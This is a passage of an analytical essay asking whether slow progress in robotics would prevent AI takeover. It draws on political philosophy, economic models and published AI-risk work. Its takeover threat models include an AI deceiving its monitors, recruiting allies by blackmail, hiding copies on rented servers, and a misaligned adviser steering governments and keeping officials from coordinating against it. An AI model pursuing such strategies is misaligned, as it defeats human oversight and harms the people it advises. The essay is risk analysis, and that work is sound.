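A detailed story can show that an order of events is possible, but not that it is likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call *AI 2027* one of many possible futures. They later clarified that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also think the story would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems to understate the skill required, because the AI must also spend years deceiving the systems that monitor it and strike a secret bargain with its Chinese rival.

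### Who would survive a takeover

Many takeovers might not end like that one. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people alive on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic is very speculative. By his guesses, about three in four takeovers would leave survivors who had lost control of their future.

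The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion after the takeover. Factories and power plants might spread until the planet was no longer habitable, for example because their heat boiled the oceans. The AI could not do this without robots or something better, so slow robotics would postpone these deaths without necessarily postponing the takeover. He attributes the rest to the takeover itself and to the smaller possibility that an AI would actively want to kill people.

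His estimate of the chance of extinction is no higher because sparing people would probably delay a powerful AI's expansion by less than a month, and an AI that cared even slightly about people might accept that delay. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would care that much. One reader of the post put that likelihood at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more probable.

A shortage of robots could raise or lower the death toll. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period, and an AI without robots would clearly need allies. But he also thinks weaker AI systems would be more likely to kill many people, because they would find it harder to secure power otherwise. His estimates leave out an AI that acquires power by paying for it and mostly keeping its side of the deals, so they do not cover every non-physical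 route to power.

### The point of no return

Several years before co-writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people worry about the wrong date. He proposed watching for the point of no return, which he defined as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. They could lose that ability years before any AI gives orders to a government, and the loss might happen gradually over several years.

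He gave three examples, none of which involves robots. A company might have safely contained a dangerous AI but have no time to convince competitors of the danger before they released their own. Weaker AI systems might be so profitable that nobody could gather the political support to restrict them. Or AI persuasion tools might have made public debate so tribal that governments could no longer take the risk seriously.

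Such a point is easier to define than to recognise. Political opposition can look permanent until an accident or election changes it, and other people might still act after the risk specialists had lost their influence. In the examples about money and public debate, people could still escape their situation, at least while AI depended on their work.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* makes a parallel argument about economic growth, which some researchers expect AI to speed up noticeably before it becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo replies that growth and a point of no return are both effects of AI, but they may require different abilities and arrive after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace workers in many jobs, and companies have to test new products and build factories, but a single system that costs a million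 dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not really accelerate until around 1850. He cautions against relying heavily on such analogies. The example shows that power can shift before economic growth accelerates, but it does not show that anyone can gain power without force, because the Europeans used warships and soldiers.

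The number of robots might likewise be a late indicator, one that changes only after the danger has arrived. An AI does not need manual skill to influence a government, and robots take time to build even after somebody knows how. At the end of their debate, Cotra and Lee named the signs they would watch, including the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots and how much of chip production is automated. These are sensible measures of how close AI is to surviving without humanity, but they might have hardly changed by the time people lose control.

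The comparison is limited because premise 1 says that an AI needs physical work and force before it can take over, and nobody claims that about rapid economic growth. Kokotajlo's argument cannot settle whether premise 1 is right, but it does mean that anyone who treats robots as an early warning has to defend that premise first. He thought the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than world output, and that value can rise without any robots.

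### Whether people could take control back

An AI that took control before it had robots would be vulnerable. Turchin points out that it would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from electricity. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still shut it down. For the AI to stay in control until robots exist, something other than robots must stop people from switching it off.

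In that scenario, people don't try to stop the AI because they don't know anything is wrong. The AI has subverted the systems that monitor it, life is improving, and each week without a disaster makes people trust it more. They could still physically stop it, but they see no reason to.

Slow robotics would lengthen this period. It lasts about a year in *AI 2027*, but on Lee's figures it could last ten years or more. Suppose people have a 10% chance (an invented number) of discovering the problem and taking back control in the first year. How much a longer wait helps depends heavily on how that chance changes in later years.

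| Years until the AI has enough robots | Chance of recovery if the yearly chance stays at 10% | Chance of recovery if the yearly chance halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 19% |

If the yearly chance of recovery stays the same, a 20-year delay makes recovery very likely. If it halves each year, nearly all the benefit comes in the first few years. An AI could lower the chance by controlling what officials learn, discrediting its critics and making itself harder to replace. New leaders, whistleblowers or a rival government could raise it again, and a longer delay would give them more opportunities to do so.

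## Whether controlling people requires force of one's own

An AI that took control before it had robots would be physically weaker than the people it ruled, as nearly every human ruler has been. An elderly king could not have beaten his own guards in a fight, but they obeyed him. Human rulers have always relied on other people for physical work and force. An AI might do the same, whereas Premises 1 and 2 together imply that it would have to rely on robots.

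### Rulers who are weaker than their subjects

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (about 1552), the French writer Étienne de la Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He thought that a tyrant's guards were mostly for show, and claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. He argued that a tyrant stays in power through a chain of people who profit from him. Five or six have his ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more run the provinces and the finances. By the end of the chain, a hundred thousand people or even millions have something to lose if the tyrant falls.

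The numbers are rhetorical, but they show how few people a ruler has to influence directly. La Boétie thought the six also influenced their chief, managing him so well that people held him responsible for their misdeeds as well as his own. An adviser can therefore govern a country in which nobody has agreed to obey the adviser. La Boétie proposed that people stop obeying the tyrant, who would then fall without their having to attack him.

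The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar argument more precisely in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He wrote that the governed always have force on their side, so their governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that these rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He allowed that a despot might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but said the despot still had to lead his soldiers by their opinion. On this account, a government is secure if the right beliefs prevail among "those who have the force in their hands", whatever everyone else thinks.

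Hume doubted that money or fear could create authority from nothing. People hope for a ruler's rewards and fear his punishments because they already expect others to obey him. An AI that tried to buy a following would run into this problem. It would have less trouble advising a government that people already obeyed, because the ministers would supply the authority. Hume also noticed that a wealthy group with no constitutional share in power may go without power for ages, while a group with even a small share can gradually enlarge it, as the House of Commons had done. An AI might gain more from a modest official role than from a large fortune.

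In *Of the Original Contract* (1752), Hume argued that only consent could first have brought people under authority, because they are nearly equal in bodily force and, until education develops them, even in mental powers. An AI without robots would have no bodily force, so it would need consent even more. But a very capable AI would have much greater mental powers than people, and people who cannot check what they are told are easier to deceive into consenting.

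### The force behind the opinion

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) gave force a more central place. He defined a modern state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory, and he agreed with the revolutionary Leon Trotsky that every state is founded on force. For example, people pay a tax demand partly because they know that bailiffs and police can enforce it. An AI with no means of enforcing its demands might win every argument and still fail as soon as an official ignored it.

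Weber wrote that force is neither the normal nor the only means states use, and that people obey out of tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in legal rules, as well as from fear and hope. A ruler also needs staff and equipment. Salaries and social honour tie the staff to the ruler, and Weber considered the staff's fear of losing these rewards the decisive bond.

This is close to Hume's view. Both men thought that a ruler depends on the loyalty of people who can use force, and neither thought that the ruler had to be strong. They differ mainly in emphasis, but that difference affects what an AI would need in order to control people. If Hume is right that opinion comes first, an AI that wins over the right people has most of what it needs. If the threat of force matters more, the AI also needs those people to keep using force when others refuse.

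Weber describes two features of the modern state that would make it easier for an AI to rule through other people. A feudal vassal supplied his own equipment for war, so his lord had to keep his loyalty. A modern officer owns none of the weapons he commands, and control of them is concentrated at the top. Modern officials also obey rules and offices more than individuals. They will usually carry out a lawful order signed by a minister without asking who drafted it, so an AI that had the minister's trust would not need to win the officials' trust as well.

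So premise 1 could be true even if premise 2 is false. Control may well require someone who can use force, but a human can fill that role. People disagree about whether a route still counts as non-physical if an AI's human followers use violence.

### What an AI could do without a body

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks they would be a serious threat, and that large numbers of AI systems without bodies would be too, for the same reason.

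Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. On the figures he uses, training it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. With the computing power that it took to train the system, its owner could run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. He wrote this in 2022 and assumed that such an AI would arrive in about 2036.

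Copies of an AI system could earn money through research and financial trading and spend it on more computers. They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises to treat them well later, and they could operate military equipment remotely. Their allies could buy land and rent servers, so the copies' headquarters would officially be human property and the authorities would find it hard to respond.

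This strongly challenges premise 2 but does not address premise 1. Karnofsky defines "defeat" as AI systems being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. In his scenario, the AI systems start with messages and money but end up with weapons, and robots help build the military equipment. He also assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate with one another, because he asks only whether they would succeed.

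*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) relies more directly on slow progress in robotics. It argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would need people to act in the physical world and human industry to supply energy and hardware. Persuasion would then be one of its most useful skills. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, the paper argues, the AI would only need to influence the leaders, who could influence everyone under them. It might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for his help, or hack computers to obtain money and blackmail material. This is much like la Boétie's chain, with an AI among the six people closest to the ruler.

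Bengio and colleagues have less evidence for what they suggest about how persuasive such an AI might become. They compare it to an adult who talks a child into something against the child's interests, and to the programs that found new strategies in the board game Go. But a Go program can practise against itself millions of times, and an AI couldn't practise that often on the same dictator. Experiments on AI persuasion, covered in a later section, are better evidence than either comparison. Their rough sketch of a takeover also ends in force, with an attack using engineered bioweapons as their example of the final step.

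Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a wider set of abilities, which he calls "cognitive superpowers". Cold Takes lists six of them. An AI could use most of them without a body, although people or machines would still have to do some physical work before the AI could benefit.

| Superpower | Needs a body? | Physical work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Researching how to build better AI | No | Making chips and supplying electricity |
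| Hacking software around the world | No | Little, if the target is online |
| Manipulating human psychology | No | Whatever the AI talks people into doing |
| Generating great wealth quickly | No | Making and delivering what the money buys |
| Planning better than people can | No | Carrying out the plan |
| Developing cheap, overpowering weapons | Not for the design | Testing, building and using them |

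Weapons are the only thing on the list that involves physical force, and an AI that ruled through existing governments would not have to invent any. The list describes what a vastly superhuman AI might be able to do, so it isn't evidence that such an AI will exist. Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superpowers, because several hundred million AI systems of ordinary human ability would be enough to create it.

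### An adviser that can only send messages

Imagine an AI system that can only send messages. It has no robots, weapons or money and cannot operate any machine. But its advice is so good that every ministry and large firm follows it. Suppose too that the system is misaligned. Its real goal is to have people run as many copies of it as possible, and nobody knows this.

Bengio and colleagues warn against assuming that an AI confined to the internet can do little, since the leader of an organisation could now do their whole job remotely. The adviser's range of action may therefore be larger than it looks.

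At first, people lose no control. When the finance ministry asks an AI adviser about a new tax, the ministry's economists check the answer, and the minister accepts it because it is right. The ministry is only delegating, because it could still manage without the adviser.

After some years, the ministry stops paying its economists, who always agree with the adviser. The minister can still say no, but she has no other plan and cannot tell good advice from bad. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, present human agency (H) has fallen far, but the chance of avoiding its permanent loss (Q) might still be high because the ministry could train new economists.

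The situation becomes much more dangerous when ministries ask the adviser about matters that affect its own position, such as whom to appoint, how to audit AI systems and whether to build more data centres. Bengio and colleagues expect that a persuasive AI could push politics towards more data centres, less regulation of AI and more concentrated power. Each recommendation might sound reasonable, but after enough of them, the people who would have objected no longer hold important jobs, the auditors use methods the adviser recommended, and nobody has built a competitor.

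People have lost control when no group that could realistically form would be able to replace the AI adviser or change its goals. One way to test this would be to reject its advice on something that matters to its goals, for example by limiting the number of data centres, and see whether the limit lasts. This would be a better test than measuring how much of its advice people follow, because ministries might follow all of it both before and after control is lost. People might lose control years before anybody tries to reject the advice.

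People would still be physically free to act. Soldiers would have the weapons, engineers would run the power stations, and someone would have a key to the data centre. Workers might also be able to bargain, which the next section considers. But people would have to know that something was wrong, expect enough others to join them, and be willing to manage without the AI's advice. An AI adviser that shaped what people knew and expected could make all of this less likely without using physical force.

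### What could go wrong for the adviser

The most obvious objection is that people can switch the machines off. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AI systems would probably get around it. Allies could rent other servers for them, or the systems could appear to work for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI skilled at hacking could copy itself onto many computers.

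The chips and electricity that AI copies need limit how many could run in secret. Suppose that an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and needs one kilowatt, including cooling. On Karnofsky's figures, each chip could run ten copies. A hundred thousand copies would need 10,000 chips and 10 megawatts, which might pass for an ordinary data centre. The full 300 million would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors, which nobody could hide. More efficient programs would need fewer chips and less power, but a hidden AI would probably start with far fewer copies than the 300 million that make his argument so alarming.

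The adviser in the thought experiment could not copy itself anywhere without help. Like the AI in *AI 2027*, it would keep running mainly because nobody saw a reason to switch it off. Switching it off would also cause immediate losses. An off switch helps only if somebody finds a reason to use it while those losses are still bearable.

Some people would refuse to follow an AI adviser whatever it offered them, but rulers don't need everyone to obey. Governments survive tax evaders and dissidents as long as enough officials and police cooperate, and people who rejected the adviser would still have to obey laws it had drafted. Who refuses matters more than how many do. One general, or the head of the company that runs the adviser, might achieve more by refusing than ten million citizens would. In a democracy, however, those who refuse can stand for office, publish their suspicions and go to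 court, and an adviser without force could stop them only if officials acted on its behalf.

Secrecy gets harder as more people join a plot. Lee thought nobody could seize the world without thousands of helpers. If 5,000 people knew the plan and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Bengio and colleagues agree that persuading people risks revealing part of the plan. They suggest that an AI might first build trust and then only nudge a person who was already choosing between two actions. A person nudged this way would know of no plot to report.

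The calculation doesn't apply to the adviser, because the adviser has no accomplices. But it can influence people only through its messages, so a complete archive of them would record everything it had done. Few human conspirators leave so much evidence. An investigator could search the archive for a pattern, such as repeatedly recommending new data centres when the case for them was weak.

Rival AI systems could do this checking much faster than people. The thought experiment excludes them by giving everyone the same adviser, but if five companies offered advisers, a suspicious minister could compare their answers. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments does not help if the AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against humans. Bengio and colleagues also think that AI systems would collude if they could achieve more that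 way, and that collusion would come especially naturally to copies of the same system because they have the same goals. These are reasons to avoid relying on copies of one model, but they do not show that systems from different developers would side with each other against their users.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that friendly AI systems might fail to stop a hostile one, because an attacker could release a virus months or years before the defenders could test and manufacture a vaccine. This is a good argument about biological weapons, but it doesn't apply to an AI that relies on persuasion, because a friendly AI could give a minister a second opinion as quickly as the hostile one gave the first. The minister might ignore it, but courts, elections and a free press would help guard against that. They also repeat Bengio's earlier argument that autocracies are more likely to make mistakes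 that favour a rogue AI, because they lack some of these checks.

Finally, a ruler who depends on people's support loses power when they withdraw it. Even emperors with guards have been overthrown by their own men. An unpopular government can survive for years by arresting its opponents, but an adviser with no force of its own can only send more messages, and the officials who read them may have turned against it too.

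However, opinion can turn without anything happening. Hume observed that a tyrant's power rests partly on the "presumed opinion of others", meaning what each person thinks everyone else believes. Suppose 100 officials all want to get rid of the adviser. One would refuse its advice alone, another would join after one refusal, a third after two, and so on to the last, who would wait for 99. The first refusal then leads all the others to refuse, one after another. But if the official who would have joined after one refusal waits for two instead, the first person refuses alone and nobody follows, although all 100 still want the adviser gone. Sociologists call this a threshold model. An adviser that helped officials write to one another could keep each of them unsure about the others.

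In the model, a system that seems secure can also collapse suddenly. Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes that people in revolutions start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to succeed together, and he argues that early warnings of an AI revolt might therefore not help much. But the same suddenness could work in people's favour. An AI without force would have to prevent every such moment for as long as it ruled, because a single one could be enough to overthrow it.

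The public might also blame the wrong party. If bad advice caused a recession, voters might replace the minister with another who consulted the same adviser. La Boétie wrote that people hold rulers responsible for what their advisers do, but also that they curse a tyrant's favourites more than the tyrant. Being close to power did not protect the favourites either. The emperor Nero had the philosopher Seneca killed, although Seneca had taught him and helped to manage his affairs.

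### How much control needs no force

An AI without force of its own could gain control more easily than it could keep it once people noticed and wanted control back. Governments already have armies, police and officials who follow orders. An AI trusted by the people at the top could direct all of these without building any robots, so premise 2 is false as it stands. But to stay in charge for decades, through recessions, scandals and changes of government, the AI would have to rely on people's dependence and confusion, where other rulers can fall back on force. There is no good historical test of whether that would work, because even the weakest kings and advisers had people who were prepared to fight for them.

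A lack of robots therefore does not rule out an AI takeover, since non-physical means could be enough. But this does not show that such a takeover is likely, or that it would be permanent if people discovered it early. How likely it is depends on how well AI systems can persuade, plan and earn money, and on whether the people they advise keep other sources of advice that they trust.

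## Whether being needed for physical work keeps people in power

Someone would still have to lay an AI's cables, repair its turbines and drive trucks at the mines that supply its metals, however good its advice was. While robots are scarce, people do these jobs and can refuse to do them or ask for something in return. Their physical work may become more valuable as AI does more of the cognitive work. On this view, slow progress in robotics both postpones a war with machines and leaves people with bargaining power in the meantime.

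The best case for finding slow progress in robotics reassuring is that people would still be needed for physical work. This argument depends on scarce physical workers earning a lot, and on their income or scarcity giving them influence over how society is run. Economists can say a fair amount about what these workers would earn, but much less about whether they would have that influence.

### Why states and markets serve people

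In *Gradual Disempowerment*, written as a warning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human interests in two ways. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

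In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work. Governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

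They use "rentier states" to show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A government funded by oil needs little tax from them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it has less reason to listen to anyone else. AI could put every government in this position if it did most of the work and most tax revenue came from its profits. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, if companies and governments kept choosing AI because it was cheaper and better than human workers.

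Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while they influence less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford even necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

In the paper, AI mostly replaces people in cognitive work. If robots remained bad at physical work, governments and companies would still need people to do it, which would preserve part of the dependence that protects people. But the paper also shows that this protection is limited, because governments have seized property, revoked rights and led people into genocide while relying on human labour throughout. Because of that reliance, governments that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed, but the people they ruled still had little control over them.

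### How scarcity raises the value of physical work

A small model shows why physical workers might do well. Let C be the amount of cognitive work in an economy, P the amount of physical work and Y the output:

Y = 2CP / (C + P)

Cognitive and physical work are complements here, so each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. For example, a thousand architects with one bricklayer will not build many houses. However much cognitive work (C) grows, output can never exceed twice the amount of physical work (2P).

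Suppose each unit of work earns what one more unit of the same kind would add to output. For physical work, that is 2C²/(C + P)². Multiplying this by P and dividing by Y gives physical work's share of all income, C/(C + P).

| Situation | C | P | Output | Share of income going to human physical workers | Their total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| AI raises cognitive work tenfold | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 |
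| AI raises it a thousandfold | 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 99.9% | 2.00 |
| Robots do nine-tenths of a larger amount of physical work | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 5% | 0.50 |

Nearly all the gains from AI go to physical workers if there are no robots. Adding robots makes output more than five times as large as in the second row, but cuts physical workers' earnings by more than two-thirds. If AI also did all the cognitive work by then, people's total earnings would have fallen from 1, which was all of output, to 0.5 out of an output of 10.

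In the model, workers compete freely for jobs, every hour of physical work is alike, and the owners of land and machines receive no separate return. The number of physical workers is also fixed, although office workers who lost their jobs would look for physical work. If that doubled P to 2 while C was 10, pay per unit of physical work would fall from 1.65 to 1.39, still well above the 0.50 it earned before AI.

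### What published models add

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, develop the same idea more fully. They argue that the benefits of extra intelligence level off because physical work limits what anyone can do with it. Better software can reduce waste in a car factory, for example, but the machines still have a maximum speed. Their model counts a job as physical if someone has to do it in person, so surgeons and classroom teachers are physical workers too. They estimate that about 30% of American workers are physical workers, based on the share who need their feet or legs to do their jobs.

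In their main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over office tasks, then fall as the people who used to do those tasks crowd into physical work. The fall depends on the amount of AI staying the same. If that amount doubles every six months during a five-year transition, wages rise quickly and then level off without falling.

The result also depends on how easily intelligence can stand in for physical work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. It is 0.5 in the small model above and 0.6 in Kording and Marinescu's main simulation. Nobody has measured it directly for intelligence and physical work, so Kording and Marinescu used a figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

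They also try a value of 1.33, which would fit a world where people often accept a video lesson instead of a teacher in the room. With that value in the small model, physical work's share of income would fall from 50% to 36% when C reached 10, and to 15% when it reached 1,000. Physical workers would still be far richer by then, with their total income up from 0.5 to about 18.

Workers' share of income also depends heavily on how much goes to the owners of machines. Kording and Marinescu's model, unlike the small model, gives these owners a return of their own. With the paper's baseline values, some of which are only illustrative, workers would receive about 35% of the physical sector's income once AI did all the office tasks. Even with unlimited AI, their share of the whole economy would approach 35%, compared with 99.9% in the small model and the 60% that American workers receive now. Slow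 robotics could therefore raise physical workers' wages while most income went to people who owned trucks, cranes and factories.

Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve much more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing, while the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months. A reader of Kording's newsletter objected that better AI would also speed up robotics and lower wages for physical work along with other wages, though it would help less with jobs that need better robot hands.

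Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can control machines well enough to do all physical work. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. He proves that, with enough computing power, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

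Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because a person who does a job saves the computing power a machine would have used. If human work and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages end up higher than before, but they stop growing while the economy continues to expand. If computers could do 99 times as much work as all people together, labour's share of income could be at most 1%. Restrepo observes that "we would not be missed" in such a world if half of us stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

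His account of the transition is more relevant to robotics. In his model, when computing power is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a job, the people who can do it earn extra because they are scarce. They lose that premium as soon as machines can do all of their tasks. Slow robotics resembles this case, so physical workers might have the most bargaining power shortly before they lose it. The loss would probably be less sudden than in the model, because building millions of robots would take time.

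Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise argue that people and machines switch from complements to substitutes once machines can do every essential task. If even one essential repair required human hands, the economy would still need people, though perhaps only the few who could do that repair.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the owners of capital have always depended on workers, and that capable AI combined with humanoid robots would end this dependence. Elites could then dismantle public education, and they would have no incentive to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. Carvalho is worried about powerful people, not misaligned AI, and calls his scenario a tail risk. But an AI in control would have no better reason to look after people it did not need. Because this part of his argument requires robots as well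 as AI, slow progress in robotics would delay the danger.

### Why necessary workers might not have power

A wage reflects what an employer would lose if one worker left, but in a strike all the workers can leave at once. In the small model, a complete strike reduces output to zero when people do all the physical work. When robots do nine-tenths of it, as in the last row of the table, the same strike reduces output by only about 5%. That figure assumes that robots can do any of the strikers' jobs. If the remaining tenth included repairs that only people could do, a strike might still stop all production.

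AI could be withdrawn too. Carvalho warns that the companies controlling AI could stage the equivalent of a labour strike by refusing to supply it to a whole country. Suppose AI has raised C to 1,000 and then stops working. If people can still do as much cognitive work as they did before AI, output falls by half, from 2 to 1. If they have lost the skills and can do only a tenth as much, output falls by 91%. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will take over. Each year without that investment would strengthen the AI's side in a dispute, even if robots did not improve.

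Physical workers would also have to act together. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people. They work in many countries for thousands of employers, and a striker loses pay immediately for a benefit that everyone would share. An employer who expects a strike can also prepare for it. In early 1974, a dispute with British coal miners put much of the country's industry on a three-day week, and the government called an election and lost power. Before the miners' strike of 1984–85, a later government stockpiled large amounts of coal at power stations. The miners gave up after a year without an agreement. Britain still needed coal, but it could wait longer than the miners. An AI that planned ahead could stockpile chips and spare parts for the same reason.

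Many workers would not know that they had anything to bargain over. An electrician might work for a contractor that maintains a substation powering a data centre, which runs an AI system that advises the government. She knows whether her wages are fair, but she has no way to tell whether the AI system is misaligned, and her employer may not know either.

Even workers who knew how much power they had might use it to ask for the wrong things. Most strikes are about pay, hours, safety or jobs, and an AI that controlled the important decisions could agree to generous terms on all of these without giving up anything it cared about. In the third row of the table, physical workers earn four times what they earned before AI, but nothing in the model gives them influence over what the economy produces or who governs it. If they had also lost any realistic way of regaining that influence, they would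 be disempowered despite their income. Workers do sometimes bargain over technology, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023, when they went on strike partly because of AI and won limits on how studios could use it.

But screenwriters do cognitive work, and cognitive workers are likely to lose their bargaining power first. Carvalho names accounting, clerical work, customer support, sales and marketing, and consulting among the industries at immediate risk, and thinks industries that rely on physical labour would follow as robots improved. Many of the people who keep powerful institutions honest, including auditors, lawyers, journalists and civil servants, also do cognitive work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and that this keeps states connected to human values. An economy could badly need electricians without needing human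 auditors, so society could keep paying people for physical work while losing those who understand and question its decisions.

### What people could still do

Votes are one answer to these problems, because a person does not need a job to vote. Carvalho says the industrial revolution did not end in catastrophe partly because the vote was extended to all adults and the welfare state was created. Voters could insist on human auditors even if no company wanted to pay for them.

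Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would protect people for long if the state no longer needed them. Politicians might still make the final decisions but depend on AI advice, like the minister in the earlier thought experiment. A government that raised little money from ordinary people would also lose less by ignoring them.

Slow progress in robotics helps keep the government dependent on workers for tax revenue. If physical workers received 91% of all income, as in the second row of the table, the government would have to tax them and would have good reason to keep them productive. If they received 5%, it could rely on taxes from AI companies, much as a rentier state relies on oil revenue. At the 35% that Kording and Marinescu's values imply, it would depend on workers less than governments do today, but it could not easily ignore them.

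Wages also leave people more independent than government payments do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a state taxed AI companies to support office workers who had lost their jobs, those workers would lose their economic influence over the state, while the state would gain influence over them. Carvalho adds that the government would have to strike a deal with the AI industry, which would gain significant power over what the government financed. A former accountant who retrained as an electrician would avoid this dependence if there were enough jobs and she could do the work. Kording and Marinescu's model leaves out the cost of changing jobs, which they acknowledge is often substantial.

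Physical control of equipment may be the best answer, because it does not require millions of people to agree. A few operators could cut the power to a data centre in minutes, and its backup generators would run only until the fuel ran out. The operators' wages are a poor measure of this power, since they earn about as much as other technicians. While people still operate the power stations, they can physically switch off even a very clever AI, although Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities will grow so much faster than human ones.

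The operators would probably wait for an order before cutting off a customer, because doing it without permission would be sabotage. A company or government that trusted the AI would not give that order.

Repair crews could slowly disable an AI system by refusing to work, because equipment fails if nobody maintains it. They are also much harder to replace with robots than people who operate controls. But a large AI system with spare machines might keep running for months or years without repairs. If the crews also maintained electricity and water supplies, other people would lose those in the meantime. The government would come under great pressure to end the dispute long before the AI stopped working.

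### Gradual loss and deliberate seizure

Slow robotics offers more protection against a gradual loss of influence than against a deliberate seizure of power. In the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence because machines replace them. Every physical job that a robot cannot do leaves someone who earns a wage, pays taxes and is needed by an employer. If millions of office workers lost their jobs, the losses would also be very visible, and those workers would have time to organise politically while the state still needed physical workers.

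Even so, being needed for physical work would only slow people's loss of power. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition forces companies to hand decisions to AI, because those that wait for slower human judgement lose business to those that don't. Companies can do this without robots. Much of the cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues describe also requires no physical work, since people can get news, advice and companionship from AI on their phones. People might remain essential to building and repairing things for decades while AI made more and more of the decisions about what to build.

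A misaligned AI that set out to gain control would have little reason to replace physical workers before it had robots. It could leave them in their jobs, raise their pay and take over only the decision-making. There would be no mass layoffs to warn them, and they could not use their bargaining power against a takeover they had not noticed. If somebody discovered the takeover before robots arrived, the workers could use that power to great effect, so slow robotics would be more useful for reversing a takeover than for preventing one.

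In both cases, it matters what people do with their bargaining power while they have it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) proposes developing AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic as AI becomes more powerful. Physical workers could support such changes by bargaining for human control of power supplies or independent audits of AI systems, as well as for higher wages. Legal rights might outlast the higher wages, which would disappear when robots ended the shortage of workers. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because a state loses less by taking rights away from people whose work and taxes it no longer needs.

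## What measurements of AI persuasion show

An AI without robots would have to recruit human helpers, and Lee doubted in 2014 that a computer could do that any better than a person. Researchers have since tested a narrow version of that claim on many thousands of people, and in written conversations AI is now more persuasive than some of the best human persuaders they could find. Whether it could persuade people to give up control is a much larger question, and how far these experiments help answer it depends on what they measure.

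### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people first rate their agreement with a statement about, say, rent controls, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to groups. One group chats with an AI that argues for the statement, and a control group chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Then everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average apart from their conversations. If the first group averages 62 at the end and the control group averages 50, the AI's effect is 12 percentage points.

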